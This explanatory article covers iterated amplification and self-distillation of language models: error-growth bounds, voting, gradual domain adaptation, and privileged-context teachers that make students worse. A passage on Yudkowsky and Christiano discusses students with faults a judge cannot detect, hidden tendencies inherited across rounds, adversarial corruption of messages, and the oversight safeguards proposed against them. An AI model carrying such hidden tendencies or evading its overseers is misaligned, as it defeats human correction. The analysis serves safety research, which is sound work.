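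The addition student did much better on cases missing from its training data. The filter had removed every sum with a carry across a join, but the student still solved such sums. Carries within a part were common in training, and the student apparently learned to carry at any position. It even surpassed its teacher. If the program assembles an answer for every test sum from 8 to 23 digits, it can be right on only the 23.3% that have no carry across a join.

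### Beyond synthetic tasks

Shin and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 language models on two more practical tasks. In one, a model with 2 billion parameters turned a list of instructions into a chain of Bash commands, each working on the output of the one before. It first learned 119 single commands, then trained on chains of two, three and four. In the first round, labels made by joining its answers for separate parts were 91% correct, compared with 8% for its direct answers.

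After three rounds, the student scored between 83% and 94% on chains of two to six commands, while the student trained on direct answers never exceeded 11%. Chains of five and six commands were longer than any in training, and accuracy on them was still rising in the last round. At length six, it rose by 21.4 points between rounds 1 and 3. Part of the early improvement came from learning the answer format, since the starting model had answered about 70% of the multi-step instructions with a single command. Most of the longer test chains contained a pair of neighbouring commands that appeared in the training data.

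A harder test used 30 commands that the student had practised only individually, never in chains. Averaged over chains of two to six commands, accuracy was 88% when none of the commands came from this group, 73% when one did, and 46% when all did. The student could write each command correctly by itself. It had learned how to combine commands in general, but not equally well for all of them.

The other task was answering questions that need several facts, such as the year in which the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The dataset, MuSiQue, supplies a breakdown of each question into parts. The model answered these parts to produce a label, and the student learned to answer the whole question from the same passages without splitting it. Students trained this way scored 11 to 17 points higher than those trained on direct answers. Accuracy on four-part questions rose during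 the first two rounds, when the training questions had only two or three parts.

In the first round, 45% of the labels were correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest, compared with 29% and 53% for direct answers. Inaccurate labels can still be useful if a developer can later check the final answers. In a separate experiment on chains of five string operations, Shin and colleagues briefly trained a model on labels that were 77% correct, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct result. The model reached 19.2% accuracy. Reinforcement learning alone stayed at zero with twice the budget, because the model never produced a correct answer to reward.

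Researchers have also used voting to train language models. *Better, Faster* (2026) describes Qwen2.5 models that learned from the most common answer among several of their own attempts. They gained 6.14% on average, slightly less than when they learned from the true answers. But voting requires answers that match exactly, as in arithmetic or multiple choice, which *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes as a strict limit. Simple voting therefore doesn't work for essays or advice.

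Most real problems also lack a simple measure of difficulty, such as the number of digits in an addition problem. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty instead. The model labels the problems on which it is most confident, trains on them, and leaves the others for a later version of itself. However, if the model is confident in wrong answers, it will label hard problems too early.

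*SeOPD* (2026) uses a scheme related to that of Zhang and Parkes. The same model acts as a teacher when it reasons at length and as a student when it answers directly. The teacher's reasoning helps it judge the student's answer.

### The missing comparison with standard distillation

Nobody appears to have compared these schemes with standard distillation at equal data and compute. The test would be fairly simple for reverse addition. Going from 16 digits to 100, one digit at a time, takes 84 rounds, about 4.2 million self-labelled sums and 126,000 training steps on top of the first 10,000. For comparison, a fixed teacher that can already add would label the same sums, and a second model of the same size would train on them in a single run of the same number of steps. Testing both models at 110 or 120 digits would show whether the rounds improved generalisation or only supplied labels.

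No available comparison isolates whether a student benefits from having a teacher that improves along with it. *Better, Faster* compares labels from a vote with the true answers, and Shin and colleagues compare labels from parts with labels from direct answers. Both show that better labels make better students.

Some of these tasks may not need the rounds. Shin and colleagues let the starting model, before any training on longer problems, split test problems into their smallest parts. Where the rule for joining answers was always valid, this usually beat the final student. The starting Bash model got 118 of its 119 single commands right, so it could have labelled chains of any length straight away. In the experiment, later rounds instead treated all but the last command as one part, which the current model answered, and by the third round about 30% of the labels were wrong. A student trained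 once on chains labelled one command at a time would have had cleaner labels and might have done better.

Lee and colleagues' addition model could not use that shortcut, because it could not have labelled 100-digit sums at the start. A fair test there must also count the computation used for labelling. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) analyses a model that tries each question several times and keeps the first answer to pass a check. The guarantee on the next model's performance becomes stronger with more questions and more attempts at each. A scheme that uses five models or many attempts for every label could therefore beat standard distillation simply by using more computation.

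## How errors grow or shrink over repeated rounds

In IDA, one student's mistakes can become the next student's training data. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed within a few rounds when they did not filter the model's answers. Theory can limit how much errors grow, but most of these limits apply only to inputs that some round has covered.

### The basic recursion

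Let ε_d be the share of questions at depth d that the student gets wrong. As in the permutation puzzle, depth is the number of times a question must be split before only lookups remain. A wrong answer can arise in three ways:

- At least one of the k subanswers from depth d−1 is wrong. Each is wrong with probability ε_(d−1), so the chance of this is at most kε_(d−1).
- The subanswers are right, but the step that combines them fails. This has probability h.
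- The amplified teacher is right, but the student does not reproduce its answer. This has probability δ.

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if they are linked. This rule, the union bound, gives

ε_d ≤ kε_(d−1) + h + δ

In the permutation puzzle, the program that splits the questions needs two subanswers and makes no mistakes of its own, so k = 2 and h = 0. Lookups are always right, so ε_0 = 0. The limit on the error rate at depth d is therefore (2^d − 1)δ. If the student miscopies 0.1% of answers, the limit rises from 0.1% at depth 1 to 3.1% at depth 5, which covers powers from 32 to 63, the hardest in the experiment by Christiano and colleagues. At depth 10, which covers powers from 1,024 to 2,047, the limit is 102.3%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

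The true error may be lower than the limit. If mistakes were independent and any wrong subanswer made the final answer wrong, the student would still get 36% of questions right at depth 10.

| Depth | One subanswer (limit) | Two subanswers (limit) | Two subanswers (independent mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 25.5% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | None | 64.1% |

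Splits that need only one subanswer make less progress per round, which can outweigh their apparent advantage in the table. Removing one shuffle at a time would take 62 rounds to reach the 63rd power, with a limit of 6.2%, while halving the power would take five rounds, with a limit of 3.1%. For very deep questions, the student must copy extremely accurately. Keeping the limit below 1% at depth 20 requires δ to be about one in 100 million.

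In practice, distillation does not always add errors. A student can average out random mistakes in its labels, though it tends to learn systematic ones. δ cannot reach zero if the teacher's answers depend on information that the student never sees.

The recursion assumes that the error rate on subquestions is the same as in training. If some subquestions come up ten times as often inside the teacher as they did in training, a 0.1% error rate in training could become 1% among the subanswers. Even when the rates match, the limit at depth d holds only for the kind of question that round d trained on. A student trained to depth 5 has no such limit at depth 6, but its amplified teacher errs on at most 6.2% of depth-6 questions because it combines two depth-5 answers.

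### What voting changes

Suppose five copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Voting on subanswers can stop errors from growing with depth. With three independent voters, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3ε². If the permutation teacher took such a vote on each of its two subanswers, the recursion would become

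ε_d ≤ 6ε_(d−1)² + δ

With δ = 0.1%, the error rate levels off at just over 0.1% as depth increases, but each question requires six subanswers instead of two.

This depends on the voters making independent mistakes. Suppose each of the five voters is wrong 10% of the time, but half of those mistakes fall on questions that all five get wrong. Voting then reduces the error only to about 5.1%, and if all the mistakes are shared, it doesn't reduce the error at all. Copies of a single student come close to sharing all their mistakes, because they have the same weights and give identical answers unless some randomness is involved. Having the voters work through a question in different ways, as in Zhang and Parkes's scheme, or training them separately, as in Lee and colleagues', makes them less alike but not fully independent.

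Majority voting can increase the average error. If a model is wrong 60% of the time on one sixth of yes-or-no questions and never wrong on the rest, its average error is 10%. On the hard questions, a majority vote over five independent answers is wrong 68% of the time, so the average error rises to 11.4%.

The voting arithmetic is valid for any input, but using it requires knowing the voters' error rates and how much their mistakes overlap. A developer can estimate these on inputs that have trusted answers, but there may be no trusted answers for inputs unlike those used in any round.

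### When the data shift gradually

In plain self-training, the current model labels slightly unfamiliar inputs without combining subanswers. How errors grow depends on how unfamiliar those inputs are.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied this in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, using two sets of images. The first was American school portraits, in which the model had to classify each student's gender. It had labels for 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935 and none for later ones, and was tested on photographs from 1969 to 1973. The second was handwritten digits, with labels only for those rotated by up to 5 degrees and a test on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees.

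| Training after the labelled images | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the final images only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Self-training in order, one small shift at a time | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The intermediate images helped only when every image differed slightly from those in the stage before. In another test, the researchers replaced a few more upright digits with strongly rotated ones at each stage. The mixture changed slowly, but each new digit was as unfamiliar as the final ones, and accuracy reached only 33.5%.

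Their main theorem covers a simpler setting:

- There are two classes, and the model is a linear classifier with weights of length at most R. To get zero loss on a point, it has to place the point on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1/R away. This distance is the margin.
- At every stage, some classifier of this kind has a low loss.
- From one stage to the next, no point moves further than ρ, which is less than the margin, and the proportions of the two classes stay the same.

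The loss runs from 0, for a point outside the margin on the correct side, to 1, for a point on the boundary or on the wrong side. If the old classifier mislabels a point after the shift, that point was at most a distance ρ inside the correct side before the shift, so its loss was already at least 1 − ρR. If the old classifier's average loss was L, it therefore mislabels at most a fraction L/(1 − ρR) of the new points.

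Those wrong labels can mislead training twice, by making a good classifier look worse than it is and a bad one look better. With unlimited data, this gives

new loss ≤ 2L/(1 − ρR) + α*

where α* is the loss of the best available classifier on the new data. If points move by a fifth of the margin, the factor multiplying L is 2.5. Over T steps the limit is 2.5^(T+1) times the initial loss, so an initial loss of 0.1% could grow to 24% after five steps, and after seven the limit exceeds 100%. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss really does grow exponentially, so no better analysis could remove this growth without further assumptions. With no shift at all, growth is at most linear.

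They also give a case in which errors disappear. In this case, each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the clouds stay well apart, and their centres move slowly. If the first classifier is close to the best one and there is unlimited unlabelled data, retraining finds the best classifier at every stage. This works because the gap between the clouds shows where the boundary should be, regardless of the previous classifier's errors.

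How the model learns from its own labels also matters. Distillation normally uses the teacher's probabilities, but a model that trains on its own probabilities already matches them, so it has nothing to learn from them. In a second run on rotated digits, definite labels gave 83.8% accuracy and probabilities gave 44.1%. Without regularisation, which in the theory keeps the weights small and so maintains the margin, accuracy was 45.8%. Probabilities from an amplified teacher do give the student something new to learn, because the teacher's answers differ from the student's own.

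The theorem's final limit applies to data the last classifier trained on. Only the first half of the argument concerns inputs that no round has trained on, and it covers only shifts no larger than the margin. In the example above, it guarantees that a classifier with a loss of 0.1% will mislabel at most 0.125% of the next stage's data before training on that data.

### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

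Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential growth with a sum:

final loss ≤ ε_0 + O(TΔ + T/√n)

plus a smaller term that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. Here ε_0 is the initial loss, n is the number of examples at each stage and Δ is the average distance between neighbouring stages. The O hides constants. The model no longer has to be linear, but its output and its loss must change smoothly, at no more than a fixed rate, as the input changes. The theorem also limits the size of the inputs and the complexity of the model, and it still covers only two classes.

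Which bound is more useful depends on the number and size of the steps. Suppose that data are unlimited and that the newer bound's hidden constant makes it rise by one percentage point when the data move by 1% of the margin. Twenty steps of that size would add 20 points to the newer bound, while the older bound, which at least doubles at every step, would be useless. But five steps of a fifth of the margin each would add 100 points to the newer bound, while the older one still limits the loss to 24% in the example above.

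The new bound also doesn't show whether self-training is better than leaving the original classifier unchanged. Its proof first shows that any fixed classifier's loss changes by at most a constant times the distance between two distributions. For the unchanged original classifier, this step limits the final loss to ε_0 + O(TΔ), with no sampling term, which is at least as good as the bound for self-training. Kumar and colleagues did prove an advantage for self-training in their setting. They showed that a classifier that began with no errors can get everything wrong after only two shifts, while gradual self-training with unlimited data makes no mistakes if some classifier can separate the classes perfectly at each stage.

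Wang and colleagues use their bound mainly to choose the stages. Taking shorter steps between the same two endpoints doesn't lengthen the path, but each additional round of labelling adds some sampling error, which suggests that there is a best number of steps. In experiments on four datasets, including the portraits and rotated digits, the error on the final data first fell and then rose as the researchers added stages.

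The limit for the retrained classifier again applies only to data from its last round. The limit for a fixed classifier applies to data outside all the rounds, but it weakens steadily with distance. Neither analysis fits addition well, because changing one digit changes the answer, and a sum with an extra digit is not a slightly shifted version of a shorter one.

### Mistakes within a single answer

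Errors can also build up while a student writes one long answer. Suppose the student departs from the teacher's next step with probability ε, as long as it has made no mistake so far. In the worst case, its first mistake puts it in unfamiliar territory and every later step is wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, this is about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Song and Zheng cite this quadratic growth.

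Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a cure in 2011, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Train a student on the teacher's own runs.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the student and repeat.

With enough repetitions, and a student able to fit all the collected data, the extra cost compared with the teacher is at most about uεT. Here ε is now the error rate in situations that the students themselves reached, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If u = 2, the expected cost in the example is about 0.2 instead of 5. But if a single wrong step can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T.

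On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to text. It addresses errors that build up within one answer, but not errors that carry over from round to round, because if the teacher is wrong about the student's situation, the student will learn the mistake. DAgger's guarantee covers only the situations that the student reaches from the kinds of starting point used in training, so it doesn't extend to new kinds of prompt.

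### A proof that solvable length can double

In the addition experiments, models labelled and learned steadily longer problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that this can work for a small transformer on a particular task. Each problem gives the value of one variable and a chain of actions that determine the rest. The model writes down the value of each variable in turn.

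How far the model generalises depends on the actions. If the actions are turns of a dial with six positions, exactly one turn moves the dial from one given position to another, whereas if they are shuffles of five items, 24 of the 120 shuffles move a given item to a given place.

At each step, the model has to attend to the current value and the next action in the text. With the dial, attending to the wrong action nearly always gives the wrong answer, so training makes the model focus sharply. With shuffles, a different action often gives the right answer by chance, so training can finish while some attention still goes to the wrong places, and longer problems contain more of them.

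For dial-like actions, training on chains of one and two steps is provably enough for chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the number of symbols in the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. For shuffles, the guarantee covers only twice the training length, and Huang and colleagues extend it by self-training:

1. The model learns short chains from correct answers.
2. It labels chains twice as long, always choosing the answer it considers most likely.
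3. It trains on those labels until its attention is focused again, then doubles the length once more.

Doubling the chain's length at most doubles the share of attention that goes to the wrong places. A share of 0.4%, for example, rises to at most 0.8%, which is still too small to change the most likely answer, so the model's labels are provably correct. Further training reduces this misplaced attention before the next doubling, so it does not build up over rounds as errors can in the basic recursion. Ten doublings raise a two-step limit to 2,048 steps, if there are enough variable names for a chain that long.

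The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The transformer has one layer and no information about the position of each piece of text, and most of its attention weights stay at zero.
- The model first learns to apply single actions, and afterwards only its attention changes.
- The vocabulary is extremely large compared with the number of actions and values.
- Training follows the average loss over all possible problems instead of a finite sample.

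The theorem also measures accuracy one step at a time, with all earlier steps correct. At 160 steps, an average accuracy of 99.9% per step could still leave a mistake in up to 16% of complete answers. The experiments used a stricter test, in which the model wrote the whole chain itself and every value had to be right. After training on chains of five steps, the model was almost perfect at 160 steps with the dial but did much worse with shuffles. After self-training at 10, 20 and 40 steps, it was almost perfect at 160 steps with shuffles as well.

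Unlike most results of this kind, these theorems limit the student's error on inputs that appeared in no training round. The limits apply only to longer chains of the same kind, up to d^c steps for the dial and up to twice the last training length for shuffles. They also depend on the student writing out each step, which an IDA student that answers directly does not do. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve the shuffling task at every length without writing intermediate steps.

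### Reliability amplification

Christiano saw the problem of growing errors two years before the first IDA experiment. If a system combines ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, the result may be bad up to 10% of the time. In 2016 he proposed a second kind of amplification, intended to make a model more reliable rather than more capable.

Three copies discuss a problem, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy goes bad independently with probability ε, the probability that at least two are bad is at most 3ε². The system can tolerate one bad copy as long as the two good ones can recognise a good proposal.

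Errors can shrink if they start small enough. In an invented example, each copy fails 0.01% of the time. Combining ten decisions raises the error rate to 0.1%, and an ideal three-way vote then lowers it to 0.0003%. But if each copy fails 5% of the time, combining ten decisions can raise the error rate to 50%, and the vote doesn't reduce it.

Christiano lists several difficulties that do not arise when copies simply vote on the answer to a sum. There may be 99 good answers and one bad one, and if the good copies cannot agree on which good answer to choose, the error stays at 1%. A task may need many decisions in a row, so the copies must agree on a plan that the others can continue if one fails. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others may persuade them. Discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, so making the system more reliable reduces its capability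 somewhat. The scheme only works if repeated rounds improve both overall.

Another objection is that some questions may make almost every copy fail, so voting would not correct the failure. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. His calculation assumes that each copy fails at random, regardless of the question. It therefore limits errors only on inputs where that assumption holds, and it gives no reason to expect the assumption to hold on inputs not covered by any round.

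### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2018 that small errors of imitation might combine into something much worse than a loss of capability. Suppose a student model is trained to imitate a trustworthy person. A perfect imitation would be equally trustworthy, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train one without already having a very powerful and possibly dangerous AI. If the imitation is imperfect, the kind of error matters more than its size. He would be fairly comfortable with a student that behaved exactly like the person but was slightly less intelligent. But a student that only seemed the same to a human judge could have any fault the judge couldn't detect.

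Yudkowsky wanted a reason to believe that good behaviour would survive both amplification and imperfect distillation. In one of his examples, the copies exchange a quadrillion messages, and an adversary can corrupt the result by influencing only a billion of them. That is one in a million, which would barely change the average error rate. The recursion allows for this in principle, since its limit would be far above 100% for a system that depended on so many answers, but it provides no way to prevent it.

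Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic, but said his approach did not rely on it. He expected imperfect students to make mistakes in many places, and wanted to ensure that these made the system less competent without making it work towards harmful ends. He thought harmful behaviour came from particular optimisation pressures, which a developer might be able to keep out of both the system's parts and the way they are combined. He also wanted two further safeguards. The first was an overseer more capable than the student, with enough access to the student's internal workings to notice harmful side effects. The second was methods for finding inputs on which a student would behave very badly, or for showing that none exist. He said he would largely give up on the approach if someone convinced him that either safeguard was impossible.

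Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about whether mistakes are scattered or tend in one direction. Votes and checks can reduce scattered mistakes. But if a student has inherited a hidden tendency from its predecessor, every copy has it, and the copies may all err in the same direction. Neither Yudkowsky in his argument nor Christiano in his reply quantifies the error, either on inputs that some round has covered or on any others.

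## Teachers that see information the student will not have

A student cannot fully reproduce a teacher whose answers depend on information the student never sees. Much of the self-distillation research published in 2026 uses such teachers, which are stronger than their students only because their prompts contain this extra information.

### One model in both roles

The idea grew out of context distillation, which Snell, Klein and Zhong described in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). A developer puts instructions, explanations or examples in a model's prompt, collects its answers, and trains the same model to give those answers without the added context. The experiments that passed on a fondness for cats worked this way, with a system prompt as the context.

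In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which Zhao, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Each training problem x comes with a worked solution r:

1. The student sees x and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, sees x and r. At every token of the attempt, it gives its own probabilities q for the next token.
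3. Training moves the student's probabilities p towards the teacher's by reducing KL(q ‖ p), averaged over the attempt.

OPSD also caps the amount that any one possible token can add to the loss, usually at 0.05.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Its teacher sees a correct attempt that the student produced earlier, or feedback from the environment. By default the teacher also changes during training, as a slowly moving average of the student's weights. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues write the loss with the divergence reversed, as KL(p ‖ q), but their own runs used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions alike.

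Self-distillation with a frozen teacher amounts to one round of amplification and distillation. It comes closer to IDA if the teacher is updated during training. But OPSD works only on problems that have already been solved, so it cannot extend the labelled range the way a teacher that splits long sums can. Its advantage is that the student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer. SDPO can work without written solutions if it has some way to tell which attempts are correct, or other useful feedback.

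### Why the student cannot match the teacher

Suppose the student has written part of an answer. Let z be everything it can see, which is the problem and the text so far. The teacher also sees a context R. Call the teacher's distribution over the next token q_R, and let q̄ be the average of q_R over the contexts that might accompany z. For each token a,

log(q_R(a)/p(a)) = log(q_R(a)/q̄(a)) + log(q̄(a)/p(a))

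Averaging both sides over the teacher's tokens and over the contexts gives

average KL(q_R ‖ p) = average KL(q_R ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

The student affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q̄, so the best possible student is the teacher averaged over contexts. The other term on the right remains however long training lasts. This term is the mutual information between the next token and the context, given z, and it measures how much the teacher's choice of token reveals about the context the student cannot see. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove this for OPSD's loss without the cap in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*.

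In an invented example, a student is halfway through a counting problem and must either add or multiply two numbers. Of the problems that look like this one to the student, half have worked solutions that use addition at this step and half have worked solutions that use multiplication. The student can also write "wait" and try a small case first.

| | "add" | "multiply" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
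| Student before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Teacher whose solution adds | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Teacher whose solution multiplies | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Best student after training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Suppose that trying a small case leads to the right operation 80% of the time, while guessing is right half the time. The teacher hardly ever writes "wait" because it has the solution and nothing to check. The student copies this habit without having the solution, so it guesses more often, and its accuracy falls from 62% before training to 51% afterwards. Over the same training, the average loss falls from 0.82 to 0.40, which is as low as training can bring it.

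Reversing the divergence changes the result little. The best student's distribution is then proportional to the geometric mean of the two teachers' distributions, which gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04.

Each problem normally has one reference solution, so a strong enough student could work out which operation is right and reduce its loss to zero. A student could also remove the loss on the training problems by memorising the solution to each one, but this would not help on new problems. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence of how the student will do outside its training distribution.

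The remaining loss also disappears if the context is the same for every problem, because the teacher then has no problem-specific information that the student lacks. A teacher whose only advantage is more computation avoids the difficulty too, since it works from the same question as the student.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much seeing the hidden solution helps. They cut off attempts by Qwen3-1.7B at various points and let the model continue with or without the solution. On attempts that had originally failed, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The solution therefore helps the teacher mainly on failing attempts. About 72% of the attempts in OPSD's training never reached a correct answer, and most of these hit the length limit first.

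### Correct answers that make a worse student

Kim and colleagues examined how privileged context affects a teacher's writing. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved in one to four of eight attempts. They varied what the model saw alongside each problem and counted its uses of ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

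| Context shown to the model | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see the full solution, it wrote much shorter answers and used fewer words that express doubt, about 5 per 1,000 tokens compared with 14 when it couldn't.

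To find out whether this affects a student, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on 800 answers the model had written unaided and the other on 800 it had written with the full solution in view. All the answers were correct. They tested both copies on two years of AIME (an American mathematics competition), the easier AMC competition, and MATH500 (a set of 500 problems).

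| Training answers | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Written unaided | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

A developer who checked only that the training answers were correct would have found nothing wrong with the second set. But those answers were also about a sixth as long, so this experiment cannot separate the loss of expressed doubt from a general habit of stopping early.

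Kim and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and uses no teacher. They penalised the model whenever it wrote one of the ten words, even in a correct answer. Its answers became shorter and less accurate. This supports the view that suppressing doubt contributes to the damage, though accuracy fell less than under SDPO. They suggest that a list of ten words misses other ways of expressing uncertainty.

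### When the student writes the text

SDPO produced a decline similar to the one in the fine-tuning experiment, even though it trains the student on-policy, on its own attempts, rather than on finished answers. Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on about 14,000 problems from the DAPO-Math-17k collection. GRPO raised its AIME24 score from 54.7 to 56.0 and its AMC23 score from 89.3 to 91.1. SDPO with the full solution lowered the two scores by about 40% and 15%. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the losses smaller, but the student still scored below the starting model.

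SDPO lowered performance by 12.1% for Qwen3-8B and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B, both in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO without the reasoning in the solution did about as well as GRPO on the training problems, but the model's AIME24 score kept falling during training.

For example, the student trained by SDPO got an AIME24 problem wrong, which was to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999, and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The student worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9. It then counted ten possibilities for each column and answered 1,000, leaving out the condition that the digits in the top row add up to 8. The model trained by GRPO included that condition, checked several examples, and got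 the right answer, 45.

Kim and colleagues call these competitions out-of-distribution because the problems are new and may need different or longer chains of reasoning, but other researchers call them in-domain for students trained on mathematics. The shift is milder than a move to a new kind of task, so a 40% loss is more worrying.

The student did worse when the teacher was updated during training than when it was frozen, even when each update moved the teacher only 5% of the way towards the student. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop, in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. IDA also builds each teacher from the latest student, so the same loop could develop if the teacher were given worked solutions in every round. Teachers that split questions or vote may not have this problem, because their advantage does not come from seeing the solution.

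Training on fewer problems also led to worse results on new ones. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems while making answers up to eight times shorter. But the smaller the training set, the more the student's scores fell on AIME24 and MATH500. GRPO did better on both tests as the number of training problems grew. A student that sees few problems can learn their solutions and has little need to express doubt, which would explain why it loses that habit in training and why the loss hurts its performance on new problems.

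### Where self-distillation helps

Hübotter and colleagues had reported the opposite pattern in science questions, tool use and programming, where SDPO was more accurate than GRPO and wrote shorter answers. These gains are in-distribution because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the tests closely resembled the training data. The 2,400 chemistry questions covered only six types of problem, with 90% used for training and 10% for testing. The programming benchmark used the same 131 problems for training and testing, although the final evaluation included hidden test cases.

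SDPO could also help with new mathematics problems when they were fairly easy. With thinking mode off, it raised Qwen3-8B's score on AMC23 from 67% to 73% and roughly halved the length of its answers. On the harder AIME24, the score fell from 25% to 23%.

The student may also keep more of its old skills. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher a demonstration of the new task and had it score the student's own attempts. They reported less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. This is likely because the teacher is the same model as the student, so its corrections stay close to what the student would have written. The old skills lie outside the distillation data, so the result is favourable evidence about how the student behaves beyond that data. But the student had those skills before training, so keeping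 them is an easier test than solving unfamiliar problems.

Some of the improvement credited to privileged context may come from another difference between teacher and student. In the usual OPSD setup, the teacher has thinking mode on and the student answers directly. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with and without solutions in the teacher's prompt, then tested it on new problems with thinking mode on. After 100 training steps, it had gained 1.80 points without a solution and 3.10 with a polished one. With the answer to a different problem in the prompt, the gain was still 1.67.

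The polished solution's extra 1.30 points were not statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for testing six kinds of context. Both with and without solutions, gains were largest on problems that the starting model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. Training apparently made an existing ability easier to use. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, a complete record of the reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 steps, but after 100 steps every version of the student was worse than the starting model.

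Zhang and colleagues also had the students write their training attempts in thinking mode. With the same teachers and solutions, training then made both models worse instead of better. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that OPSD improved Qwen3-1.7B at first when only the teacher had thinking mode on, but made it steadily worse when the student had it on too.

Zhang and colleagues' results complicate the explanation based on suppressed doubt, because their teachers made words such as "wait" less likely in both setups, including the one in which the student improved. When they left such words out of the loss, the student used them about as often as before. But they tried this only where training already helped, so they did not test whether it could prevent the drop in performance in thinking mode. The effect of suppressing doubt may depend on how much the student needs to reconsider its work,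 which would also fit the difference between chemistry and competition mathematics.

The student's measured uncertainty doesn't settle the matter either. Kim and colleagues found that SDPO reduced the DeepSeek model's average entropy per token from 0.378 to 0.248. Hossain and colleagues found that an OPSD student ended with an entropy of 0.70, compared with 0.49 for one trained on successful attempts. Both findings are consistent with the averaging result, which implies only that the best student is at least as uncertain as its teachers are on average. In the counting example, the student's entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.78, which is still about twice the teachers' 0.38.

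### Choosing what the teacher sees

The simplest remedy, asking the teacher to sound less certain, helped only a little. Kim and colleagues told a teacher that could see the full solution to solve the problem from scratch and express as much uncertainty as possible. Its answers contained 31.4 words of doubt on average, up from 8.8 but far below the 182.5 in answers written without the solution. The student did slightly better on AIME24 but still lost much of its original ability.

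Attempts to limit how far the student drifts have had mixed results. Freezing the teacher helped, but cutting the learning rate to a tenth only delayed the decline. OPSD's cap on the loss can even work against the teacher's preferences. For example, the student might give three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The third token's contribution to the loss is far above the cap, so that term no longer raises the token's probability. The remaining terms lower the score from which the student computes that probability. The probability still rises slightly here, because the first token's score falls further. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the effect could nevertheless add to the drift.

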